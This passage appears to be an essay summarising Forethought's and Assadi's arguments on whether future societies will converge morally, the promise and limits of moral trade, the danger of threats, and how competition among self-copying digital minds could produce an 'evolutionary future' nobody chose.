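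People agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. A society that can give people nearly anything will have to decide what these things are for, and someone who wants the most pleasure possible may then want a very different world from someone who wants people's preferences satisfied. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. People who start together and walk in any direction are still close after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

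Past moral progress is also a poor guide to how the powerless will fare. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens can't do. Future developers could even design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain.

Better reasoning might not close the gap. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, they may seem so strange that people who learn them are unwilling to act on them. If there are no such truths, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. But societies might still agree on the minimum that the weak need. Forethought asks whether they would agree on nearly the best possible future, and they could disagree about that while all opposing torture. Still, its argument is a reason not to assume that intelligence alone will lead every agent to care about the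 weak.

Forethought is more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. For example, if most people want an ordinary good life and a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they want. Similarly, a minority that cares about digital minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating those minds well, if doing so required little sacrifice. Like Bob's dog, the digital minds would depend on having an advocate with something to trade.

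Trade achieves less when both sides want as much as possible of the same resource. It can also fail if only a few people hold power, because those who care about the weak may not be among them. It can fail, too, if a majority bans something that only a minority values.

Threats could do more damage. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for helping animals. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals are worse off because he cared about them. Forethought warns that carrying out such threats could destroy much of the future's value even if it used only a small share of the future's resources, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. Forethought isn't confident that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented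 these threats.

### Competition or choice

These agreements depend on someone being able to choose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land and so could support larger populations. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers usually won. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. No one could have prevented this, because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the world.

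Digital minds could change much faster because they could copy and modify themselves. Competition might favour minds that enjoy work more or are more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, minds might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Such agents could still keep contracts and punish cheats, so the cooperation that contractarians predict might survive even if nobody was left to benefit from it.

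Assadi identifies three things that could stop this process: a world government, strong coordination between powerful groups, or defences so good that a society could ignore its competitors. If competition is certain to prevail without any of these, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three failing to appear. Someone who gave each a 60% chance, supposing the others had failed, would have to give an evolutionary future a chance of at least 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. He argues only that people need to be very confident about at least one of the three before they can dismiss an evolutionary future.

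He accepts that many societies now keep practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. But he thinks this freedom may depend on incomes far above subsistence and on technology that changes too quickly for competition to eliminate such practices. If growth ends and populations rise until most people struggle to survive, they will have less to spend on anything else. Buchanan and Powell's account of inclusive morality as a luxury good has a similar implication, because an agent that spends resources on the powerless could lose ground to rivals that don't.

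Assadi cautions that stopping this kind of competition may be impossible or may create other serious risks. A world government strong enough to end competition, for example, might have no rivals able to bargain with it. The powerless would then be safe only if the government already cared about them.
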